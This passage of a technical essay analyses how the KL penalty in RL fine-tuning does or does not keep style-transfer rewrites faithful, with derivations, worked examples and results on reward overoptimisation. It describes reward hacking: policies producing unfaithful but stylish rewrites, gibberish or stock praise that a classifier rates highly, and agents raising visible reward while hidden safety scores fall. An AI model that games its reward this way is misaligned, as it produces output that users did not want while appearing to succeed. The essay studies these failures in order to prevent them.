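Liu and colleagues credit the KL penalty with limiting how much meaning ASTRAPOP's rewrites lost. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which we can use to work out when the penalty can limit this loss.

### The reference model, reweighted

For one source text x, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

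J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y | x) · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Because r equals β · ln exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y | x) · ln [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The expression under π(y | x) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to 1. Dividing each value by their total, Z(x), turns it into one:

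π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the one best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof in a few lines. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the result follows from the objective and doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

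This is the reweighting formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. For any two rewrites a and b of the same source,

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = [ π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x) ] · exp( (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β )

If the reward measures only style, only the reference model's probabilities can steer the policy toward outputs that keep the meaning. In the earlier example with two outputs for the song lyric, the reference model gives the opening of *Richard III* a probability of 0.1. The best policy gives it about 0.45 at β = 0.2 and more than 0.99 at β = 0.05.

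### Three rewrites of one sentence

Suppose a source text has three possible rewrites. The first is faithful but plain, with a style score of 0.2. The second is faithful and stylish, with a style score of 0.7. The third has a style score of 1.0 but loses the meaning entirely. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Faithful rewrites score 1 on meaning, and unfaithful ones score 0. The best policies are as follows.

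| Policy | Plain, faithful | Stylish, faithful | Unfaithful | Average style | Average meaning | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 2.14 |

At β = 0.1, the policy writes the unfaithful version four times out of five, even with the penalty in force.

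Now suppose the reference model gives the unfaithful rewrite a probability of only 0.0005, and the difference goes to the stylish faithful rewrite, raising its probability to 0.2995. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the three rewrites probabilities of about 0.015, 0.953 and 0.032. Average meaning is 0.97 and average style is 0.70. The reward and β are unchanged, so the whole improvement comes from the reference model.

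The protection has a limit that a short calculation can locate. The unfaithful rewrite overtakes the stylish faithful one when β falls below

(difference in style score) / ln(ratio of reference probabilities)

The threshold for β is 0.3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.19 with the first reference model and 0.3 / ln 599 ≈ 0.047 with the more careful one. Making the bad rewrite a hundred times rarer lowers the threshold only about fourfold, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the ratio. At β = 0.05, just above the new threshold, average meaning has already dropped to 0.60.

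The example also shows why KL divergence is a poor guide to how well a policy preserves meaning. A policy 0.99 nats from the first reference model has an average meaning score of 0.58, while one 1.18 nats from the second scores 0.97.

Real supervised models may be nearer to the careless reference model than to the careful one. Human judges accepted only 56.7% of STRAP's formality rewrites as paraphrases when Krishna and colleagues sampled loosely. One remedy is to sharpen the reference model before reward training by lowering its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier and rare ones rarer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) lowered it to 0.7 for the style tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, although their aim was better samples in general. At that temperature, if two possible tokens start at 95% and 5%, the rarer one falls to about 1.5%. Sharpening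 doesn't help where the reference model's most probable rewrite is unfaithful.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as a Bayesian update. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the distribution over what was plausible before seeing the evidence, and multiplies it by how well each possibility fits the evidence. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) measures the fit to the evidence, and π* is the result, called the posterior.

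If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a text is Shakespearean, and β is 1, then π* is exactly the reference model's distribution over rewrites, conditioned on the rewrite being Shakespearean according to the classifier. A β of 0.2 raises the classifier's probability to the fifth power, as if five independent classifiers had all assigned the text the same probability. Because there is only one classifier, any mistake it makes also counts five times. ASTRAPOP's native-language reward uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm, so the correspondence with conditioning is looser, but a small β exaggerates the evidence in the same way.

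Without a KL penalty, there is no prior, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. They note a case for tolerating it in translation and summarisation, where users may want only the best output. The same could be said of style transfer if the highest-scoring rewrite is faithful to the original, but a style-only reward does nothing to ensure that.

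Korbak and colleagues think it is useful in practice to distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. In the three-rewrite example at β = 0.1, the target distribution puts most of its probability on unfaithful rewrites, so a better optimiser would lose more meaning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account so far offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

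### The penalty on single tokens

A language model computes the probability of a rewrite by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio for the whole rewrite is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. A training program can subtract β times each token's log-ratio from the reward as the token is generated. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) do this in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* because the text is scored only at the end. If the policy gives "winter" a much higher probability than the reference model does, the program applies the penalty at that token.

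The penalty is summed over tokens, so the same β restrains long texts more than short ones. Suppose every token in a rewrite is 5% more probable under the policy than under the reference model. The log-ratio is then about 0.4 nats for a lyric of 8 tokens and 6.2 nats for an essay segment of 128. At β = 0.2, the penalties are 0.08 and 1.25. The second exceeds the native-language classifier's maximum score of 1.

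Many reinforcement learning programs discount rewards, giving less weight to those that arrive later, which can also change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews for 48 tokens, with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward and a discount factor of 0.95 per token. At the first token, the final score counts for about 9% of its value, while the token's own KL penalty counts in full. When they removed the discount, the sentiment score rose from 0.605 to 0.651, but perplexity also rose, from 33.5 to 41.0. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, so the continuations had become less natural. The formula for π* assumes no discounting, so it describes discounted training only approximately.

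### Fixed and adaptive β

The exponent in the formula is r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Values of β from different studies are therefore comparable only if the rewards have similar ranges. This matters even within ASTRAPOP, whose PPO runs used β = 0.2 for both tasks. Leaving aside the length penalty, the native-language reward runs from 0 to 1, so the best policy can multiply the odds of one essay rewrite over another by at most exp(5) ≈ 148. The Reddit reward adds two terms and can run from 0 to 2 if the cosines lie between 0 and 1, which raises the limit to exp(10) ≈ 22,000.

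If 1% of the reference model's rewrites are unfaithful, a factor of 148 could in principle let the best policy raise that share to 60%. Actual gaps in style score are usually much smaller than the gap that produces this factor. If the unfaithful rewrites all score 0.3 higher than the faithful ones, the share rises from 1% to about 4%.

With a fixed β, nobody knows in advance how far the policy will drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let β adjust during training:

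e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the policy has drifted too far, β rises and strengthens the penalty. The adjustment is slow because clipping limits each change to 2%. With the policy at 15 nats and a target of 10, β would take about 35 updates to double, and the policy can keep exploiting a fault in the reward in the meantime.

An adaptive β limits how far the model drifts from the reference model, but not in which direction. Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. Restricting a model to one kind of output requires a KL divergence of −ln p nats, where p is how often the reference model already produces that kind. With a target of 10 nats, a policy could therefore produce only unfaithful rewrites, even if just one in 22,000 of the reference model's rewrites were unfaithful.

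### How programs estimate the divergence

No program can compute the KL divergence exactly, because the sum runs over every possible text. Programs estimate it from the policy's own samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compare two common estimators in *A Comedy of Estimators*. For each token, let q be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

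K1 = −ln q

K3 = q − 1 − ln q

K1 is the log-ratio from the earlier sections. K3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. Both give the right KL divergence on average, but they don't both give the right gradient, which is the direction in which training should change the policy.

The policy affects the divergence in two ways: it determines which texts the program samples, and its probabilities appear in the estimate. PPO usually subtracts the estimate from the reward, so the update accounts only for the first effect. GRPO made it common to add the estimate directly to the loss, where the update accounts only for the second. With K1, the second effect averages out to zero, because raising the probability of some tokens means lowering the probability of others. K1 therefore gives the correct gradient on average when it is in the reward, but adds noise and no penalty when it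 is in the loss.

| Estimator | Position | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

The last column comes from experiments in which Shah and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With K1 in the loss and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1, one model became unstable at two of these values and the other at three. The configuration with correct gradients also gave better results, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. All of this applies to training on fresh samples. When the samples come from an older version of the policy, none of the four configurations has a correct gradient.

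In these experiments a program checked the answers, so the results don't show how the estimators affect meaning when the reward is faulty. But there is a mathematical reason for concern about putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does. For a single token, K3's average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped. This penalises the policy for no longer producing text that the reference model favours, but penalises it much less for producing text that the reference model almost never writes.

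A simplified example that treats a whole rewrite as one token shows the difference. The reference model writes a faithful version with probability 0.95 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.05, and the policy moves to 0.5 for each. The intended divergence is 0.83 nats and the swapped one is 0.49. If the unfaithful version has a reference probability of 0.0005, the intended divergence rises to 3.1 nats and the swapped one only to 0.69. The KL penalty protects meaning by heavily penalizing outputs that are rare under the reference model, and the swapped version largely fails to do this. A developer who uses GRPO for style transfer would have good reason to move the penalty into the reward and use K1.

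### Sentiment rewards with and without a penalty

The most direct experiments reward a model for positive sentiment and then remove the KL penalty. The task is text continuation, so there is no source meaning to preserve, but the continuation should still fit the text before it.

Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 continue excerpts from novels and used the output of a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the model produced the same gibberish for three unrelated excerpts, including the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for entropy, which rewards variety, made the output somewhat more varied, but it was still gibberish.

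With the penalty, the same kind of reward gave readable English that didn't always suit its context. For example, one excerpt has a woman standing up as calmly as she can to face a man named Gunnar, and one continuation is "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues deliberately asked people to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. ASTRAPOP divides the work in much the same way, but uses a classifier or an embedding model instead of people to judge style.

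They also used the reweighting formula to check how close PPO came to the best policy. They sampled many continuations from the reference model, weighted each by exp(r/β), and compared the resulting reward with that of the trained policy at the same KL. After 2 million training samples, the policy was well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Stopping early therefore also restrains the policy, separately from the penalty.

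Ramamurthy and colleagues measured the penalty's effect using film reviews, with five runs per setting, and asked people to rate 100 continuations from each model.

| Model | Classifier's sentiment score | Perplexity | Human rating, sentiment | Human rating, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
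| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |

Without the penalty, the model learned to add stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the preceding text in the review. This is the closest result in these experiments to the opening of *Richard III*, because the added text scores well but does not depend on the input.

The penalty reduced the damage, but it also reduced the gain by a similar proportion. By the human ratings, the penalised model had about 38% of the unpenalised model's gain in sentiment and about 32% of its loss in coherence. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from changing the model less. Perplexity rose only 17% as much as it did without the penalty, so the penalty may protect fluency better than it protects relevance to the context. The raters agreed only weakly, so the exact percentages from their ratings are unreliable.

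The same study also tested NLPO, a variant of PPO that prevents the policy from sampling tokens that have low probability under a recent copy of itself. Without a KL penalty, NLPO reached a sentiment score of 0.858 and a perplexity of 41.4. Both are slightly better than PPO's results without the penalty, but the perplexity is still far above the 33.8 that NLPO reached with it. NLPO's restriction shifts as the policy drifts, as PPO's clipping does, so it can't replace a fixed reference.

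The choice of reference model also matters. A KL penalty can only hold a policy near what the reference model does, so a reference model that rewrites badly gives little protection. Ramamurthy and colleagues also trained models to write a sentence from a list of concepts, or to describe a table. The untrained model was poor at both tasks, and a KL penalty toward it pushed the policy into repeating parts of the input. Using a supervised model as the reference reduced the problem.

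Other studies plot the reward a method reaches against its KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues built such a test for DPO, in which a model completes film reviews from their first 2 to 8 tokens and a sentiment classifier supplies the true reward. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found in a similar test that DPO gains reward efficiently as it diverges, and that the paper's own variants gain more for the same divergence. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) varied β from 0.025 to 1 and treats high reward at low KL as the way to avoid reward hacking. All three define the classifier's score as the goal. Their plots show how much reward a method gains for a given divergence, but a policy that ignored its input could do just as well on them.

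### Whether the penalty preserved meaning in ASTRAPOP

The sentiment experiments make it plausible that the penalty helped ASTRAPOP's PPO models, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. They list a single PPO coefficient, 0.2, and no run without the penalty. For DPO, they tried four values of β between 0.1 and 0.5 and kept 0.5, the strongest penalty. They don't report scores for the other three.

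The CPO models are the best evidence against the explanation, because they had no KL penalty toward the reference model and still kept nearly the same SBERT score on Reddit as the PPO and DPO models. Their score dropped more on the essays, but they also changed the style much more. CPO's likelihood term may have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

Several other features of the training limited drift in all three versions. One was Liu and colleagues' use of LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With their settings, these matrices contain about 8.4 million trainable numbers, or 0.12% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The limit is weaker than that percentage suggests, since matrices of the same size had been enough to teach the model to rewrite.

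DPO and CPO used low learning rates, a twenty-fifth of the rate in the supervised stage. PPO's rate was seven times higher than theirs and matched the one Ziegler and colleagues used for style tasks, so a low rate is unlikely to explain PPO's results by itself. The length of training may matter more. If each of the 20,000 Reddit posts appeared once per epoch, six epochs gave about 120,000 rewrites, or 6% of the 2 million samples in Ziegler and colleagues' main runs. Training may have ended before ASTRAPOP's PPO models began producing the worst outputs, which would also fit their small gains in style.

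The choice of settings could also have helped. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes and kept the combinations that performed best. If they judged performance by the joint score, which includes SBERT, they would have rejected settings that produced rewrites with a lot of lost meaning.

Human raters scored STEER above the CPO model on content. STEER used a KL coefficient of 0.025, an eighth of the value in ASTRAPOP's PPO runs. Its reward also includes a meaning score, which may be why a weak penalty was enough. The raters saw no PPO rewrites, so there is no human evidence on what ASTRAPOP's penalty achieved.

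A proper test would train the same model on the same style reward at several values of β, including zero, and have people compare the rewrites with their sources. There appears to be no such experiment on rewriting from 2025 or 2026, though a small one would be easy to miss. The closest recent work is the story-writing study by Liu, Bahja and colleagues, who tuned β on the Mark Twain model to keep training stable. Their task has no source text to preserve, and their reward gives 30% of its weight to content and 10% to completeness, so the study can't show how much meaning a KL penalty preserves when the reward measures only style.

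## Where the KL penalty falls short

The clearest measurements of how a KL penalty affects real quality come from general instruction-following and summarisation, where researchers have tracked how quality changes with distance from the reference model. Nobody appears to have done the same for meaning in rewritten text.

### Quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to know the true quality of a model's answers at many points in training. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to rank the answers in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those rankings. Finally, they used PPO to maximise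 a small reward model's score.

That score, the proxy reward, went up. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the curve. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient, and these runs had no KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the slope of the curve is 0.6 − 0.4 ln d, which reaches zero when ln d = 1.5. The gold reward therefore peaks at d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gain of about 1.8, and the gain falls back to zero by 148 nats.

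The KL at which gold reward peaks is sensitive to the constants. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 nats to about 106, so a distance that is safe with one reward model can be well past the peak with another. Policy size mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL.

A style classifier is probably a worse proxy than any of the small reward models. Those models were inaccurate, but they learned from rankings that reflected everything the gold model rewarded. ASTRAPOP's classifier learned from labels that don't indicate whether a rewrite is faithful, so there is no reason to expect a peak at a similar KL distance.

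Gao and colleagues also repeated the training with several strengths of KL penalty. At any given KL, the gold reward was the same for every strength. The penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". Penalised runs earned more proxy reward at a given KL, but with no measurable gain in quality. The reweighting formula predicts the higher proxy reward, since the best penalised policy has the highest proxy reward available at its KL. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

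In text rewriting, a developer might get the same protection without a KL penalty by keeping a copy of the model from early in training. That would explain why, in the film-review experiments, the penalty reduced the gain in sentiment and the loss of coherence by similar proportions. Either way, the developer needs a measure of meaning from outside the reward to know where to stop.

DPO and similar methods show the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat the ones in the dataset. For all three losses, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted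 it well. With small values of β, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

IPO drifted less than the other two at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. A likely reason is that the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two log-ratios in a preference pair, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. This could matter for pairs ranked by a style classifier, because nothing in those pairs stops DPO from widening the gap.

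For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little relation to the quality of the summaries, so a developer could not have found the peak in quality by watching them.

### Setting the budget from the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tie the right distance to the amount of preference data behind the reward model. In their simplified mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. Suppose the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the reference model. The average gain in true reward is then at most

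σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, a larger KL budget allows a larger gain. When the other term is smaller, the data are the limit, and moving further only risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, which works out at about 2.3 more nats for every tenfold increase in data.

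They tested the role of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small reward models, each trained on a number of comparisons, M, between 600 and 300,000. For each reward model, they picked the response it scored highest from sets of up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any set size. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, and a line in √M explained 80.3%. A line in ln M did almost as well as the first, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the peak grows slowly with M. The 500-fold increase in data raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

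Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and left policy training and human preferences to future work. Applying the rule to style transfer is difficult for a more basic reason, which is that M counts comparisons that carry information about the true goal. A million more essays labelled by native language would improve a style classifier but add no information about faithfulness, so they wouldn't justify letting the policy move any further if doing so loses meaning.

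### Large rewards at a small distance

A KL budget is useful only if a policy close to the reference model can't do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL budget can fail completely when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

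Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference model. Errors above 1,000 occur in one output in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference model, raises the average reward by about 10 or more with a KL of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million can get the same increase from one output in 100,000, with a KL of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of its outputs are the same as before, so the true quality has hardly changed. With still rarer and larger errors, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping the KL arbitrarily small.

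The KL penalty works when reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and relaxing it then lets true quality rise. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of outputs would have increased the KL divergence by over 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

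A classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can't produce this limiting case. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any score with that range can change by at most √(KL/2). This applies to a meaning score as well as a style score, whether or not the reward includes meaning. The average meaning score can fall by at most 0.1 if the policy is 0.02 nats from the reference model, and by at most 0.5 at 0.5 nats. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which is the score's full range, so it no longer rules out any loss of meaning. Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats, far above that level.

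Bounding the reward also doesn't satisfy the requirement that errors be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a normal distribution and the proxy is wrong only about outputs within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But if they are large enough, nearly all the outputs with the highest proxy scores are mediocre ones that the proxy overrates.

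When a reward measures only style, its error depends much more strongly on the value of the whole rewrite. The error is the style score minus that value, so it is largest when a rewrite is stylish but unfaithful. If unfaithful rewrites have better style scores, selecting for the reward also selects for lost meaning.

### Too strong to restyle, or tied to a poor baseline

When the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is very small, Pinsker's inequality limits how far the average meaning score can fall, but it places the same limit on how far the style classifier's average score can rise. If the meaning score can fall by at most 0.1, the style score can rise by at most 0.1.

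In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty can hold back learning on other tasks too. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on dialogue, scored by a learned reward model, and on programming problems, scored by running the code. With a fixed KL penalty, both the distance from the reference model and the reward levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward climbed for a while and then collapsed.

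The KL penalty doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, because it depends only on how rare an output was under the reference model. If a faithful rewrite in strong Shakespearean English and the opening of *Richard III* are equally rare, the penalty for making either more common is the same. Supervised models often miss the target style, as the training before the reward stage showed, so the best rewrites may well be rare. A penalty that suppresses the *Richard III* lines would then suppress those rewrites too.

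A strong penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes. Human judges accepted 76% of STRAP's most careful formality rewrites as paraphrases. A policy that matched that model exactly would still lose the meaning in the other 24%. A style reward does not penalize lost meaning, so training on it does nothing to correct these failures and can make them more common if they score well.

The KL penalty can't prevent content from being lost before the model sees the text. If a paraphrase has dropped a detail, as in the STRAP example with the straws of carbon, the policy and the reference model both work from an input without it. The penalty compares their outputs for that input, so the KL divergence can be zero even though the detail is missing. Pang and colleagues found repetition despite a large KL penalty, a similar warning that staying close to a baseline doesn't exclude every kind of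 deterioration.

### Turning the classifier into a pass or fail test

One way to weaken the incentive for extreme style is to give a reward of 1 to any rewrite whose classifier score reaches a threshold and 0 to the rest. Making a passing rewrite more Shakespearean then doesn't increase its reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how a KL penalty affects which policy is best under a binary reward. Without the penalty, every policy whose outputs all pass is equally good, including one that always writes the same sentence. As the penalty's weight β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model, the distribution obtained by sampling the reference model repeatedly and keeping only the outputs that pass. Of all the policies whose outputs always pass, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

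In the earlier example with three rewrites, rewarding the style score directly at β = 0.1 produced the unfaithful rewrite 80% of the time. If the reward is instead pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5, the plain rewrite fails and the other two pass. Keeping only the reference model's passing rewrites preserves their proportions of 0.25 to 0.05, so the stylish faithful rewrite appears 83% of the time and the unfaithful one 17%. Lowering β moves a policy trained on the pass/fail reward toward these shares, whereas with the score as the reward it pushes the unfaithful share toward 100%.

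Filtering by style preserves meaning only if most of the rewrites that pass are faithful, which depends on where the developer sets the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, only the unfaithful rewrite passes, so the filtered model writes nothing else.

Pass or fail rewards also make β easier to interpret. If a share A of the reference model's outputs pass, the best policy's share μ satisfies

μ / (1 − μ) = [ A / (1 − A) ] · exp(1/β)

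For 90% of outputs to pass, β should be 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's outputs pass and 0.45 if half do. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing the target share first and deriving β from it.

Filtering a model's outputs to keep only one kind gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model is −ln A, where A is the fraction of outputs kept. STRAP passed its style classifier 48.4% of the time in the eleven-style test, so keeping only the outputs that passed would give a divergence of about 0.73 nats. A policy with a KL target of 10 nats could diverge by over nine nats more, and could lose meaning in doing so.

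The calculation assumes that the policy can become the filtered model. A neural network often can't, because it writes one token at a time and would have to adjust its choices at every step to match the filtered probabilities. Learning to repeat one passing output is much easier. Dymetman illustrates this with three-token sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s that pass if the first and last tokens match. The policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it couldn't compare the last token with the first.

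Nine sequences passed, but at β = 0.2 the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to three of them: 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. Policies of the same restricted type could have come much closer to the filtered model, but the reward favoured those whose outputs passed most often.

Dymetman's example has no source text, so it doesn't directly cover rewriting. For style transfer, the filtered model has to produce different passing outputs for different sources. A single famous passage that passes for every source is much simpler to learn. Lowering β to raise the pass rate could therefore bring back the *Richard III* problem that the threshold was meant to reduce.

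### The case for dropping the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now train without a KL penalty. Their reward usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, so a high reward means the answer is right. In that case, a penalty mostly keeps the model close to a weaker version of itself.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) give some support for this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. They trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and found that training on the answer reward alone was stable. One model scored 51.5% on a standard test both at its best checkpoint and at the end of training, and another scored 66.8% and 66.9% respectively. Over-optimisation would have made the second score lower than the first.

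When Mittal and colleagues added a KL penalty, accuracy was better and steadier at lower values of β. This may be partly due to their reference model, a sharpened version of the original that put more probability on outputs that were already likely. Training toward such a reference was unstable even without the answer reward. They note that large-scale recipes exist both with and without the penalty, and that the ordinary KL penalty has been of most interest for tasks that a program can't verify and where reward hacking is a risk.

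A checkable reward doesn't guarantee stability either. The unconstrained model in Ma and colleagues' programming experiment collapsed even though its reward came from running the code. Ma and colleagues used PPO, while Mittal and colleagues used a different algorithm on different problems, so we can't tell from these two results whether the algorithm or the problems made the difference.

Even in mathematics, training tends to damage qualities the reward doesn't measure. Dymetman cites several studies in which models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than the original model. The reward scored each answer separately and gave no credit for variety, so training made the answers less varied. This loss is often acceptable to someone who needs one correct answer.

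A more direct test of omission uses small simulated worlds in which an agent earns a visible reward while researchers record a hidden safety score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of these worlds for language models. Training raised the visible reward, but the safety score didn't improve and sometimes got worse. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 14 billion parameters and after changes to the prompts, the way training assigned credit to individual actions, and the entropy term that encourages exploration.

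Style transfer with a style-only reward is much more like these worlds than like mathematics. Text that ignores the source can earn the highest reward, and the film-review model trained without a penalty did learn to add stock praise to unrelated reviews. The success of reasoning training without a KL penalty is therefore not a reason to remove the penalty here, where it is the only part of the objective that favours faithful rewrites, although it does so indirectly and incompletely.

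### Stronger and more selective constraints

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak on outputs that were rare under the reference model. They propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. If ρ is an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the KL divergence averages ln ρ over the policy's outputs, while the chi-squared penalty averages ρ. For an output that has become 100 times as likely, ln ρ is 4.6 and ρ is 100.

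The choice of penalty affects how far the best policy can move from the reference model. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by up to exp(R/β). Under a combination of the chi-squared and KL penalties, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 for the KL penalty and 11 for the combination.

Huang and colleagues apply this to preference pairs in χPO, a small change to DPO. χPO replaces β ln ρ in the DPO loss with β(ρ + ln ρ), and clips very large differences in this term between the two outputs in a pair. As an output becomes much more likely than under the reference model, the added ρ grows far faster than the logarithm.

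The three-rewrite example shows how much this might help. A fair comparison holds the average style score fixed, because any penalty can protect meaning by preventing changes to the text. The best policies at an average style score of 0.71 are as follows.

| Penalty | Plain, faithful | Stylish, faithful | Unfaithful | Average meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.245 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
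| Chi-squared and KL, β = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The chi-squared version gets more of its style from the faithful rewrite because the unfaithful one is rarer under the reference model and reaches the stricter limit sooner. The improvement is moderate and would be smaller if the two stylish rewrites were equally likely under the reference model. With reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 and the same average style, average meaning would be about 0.50 under the KL penalty and 0.53 under the combined penalty.

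The main evidence for χPO is a proof that, with enough preference data, its policy does nearly as well as any other policy whose outputs the reference model covers reasonably well. DPO has no such guarantee, since it can do badly if the data cover any candidate policy poorly. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a likelihood term to DPO, the remedy that reduced likelihood displacement, doesn't provide the guarantee for realistic models.

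The proof assumes that the preferences come from the true reward, with random noise. If a style classifier supplies the labels, the guarantee covers only how well the policy scores on style, not whether it preserves meaning. Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, where people's preferences can reflect accuracy as well as style.

Long texts could also be a problem for a chi-squared penalty on whole texts. If every token in a rewrite is 5% more probable than under the reference model, ρ is about 1.5 for a lyric of 8 tokens but about 515 for an essay segment of 128 tokens. A value of β that suits the lyric might therefore prevent almost any restyling of the essay.

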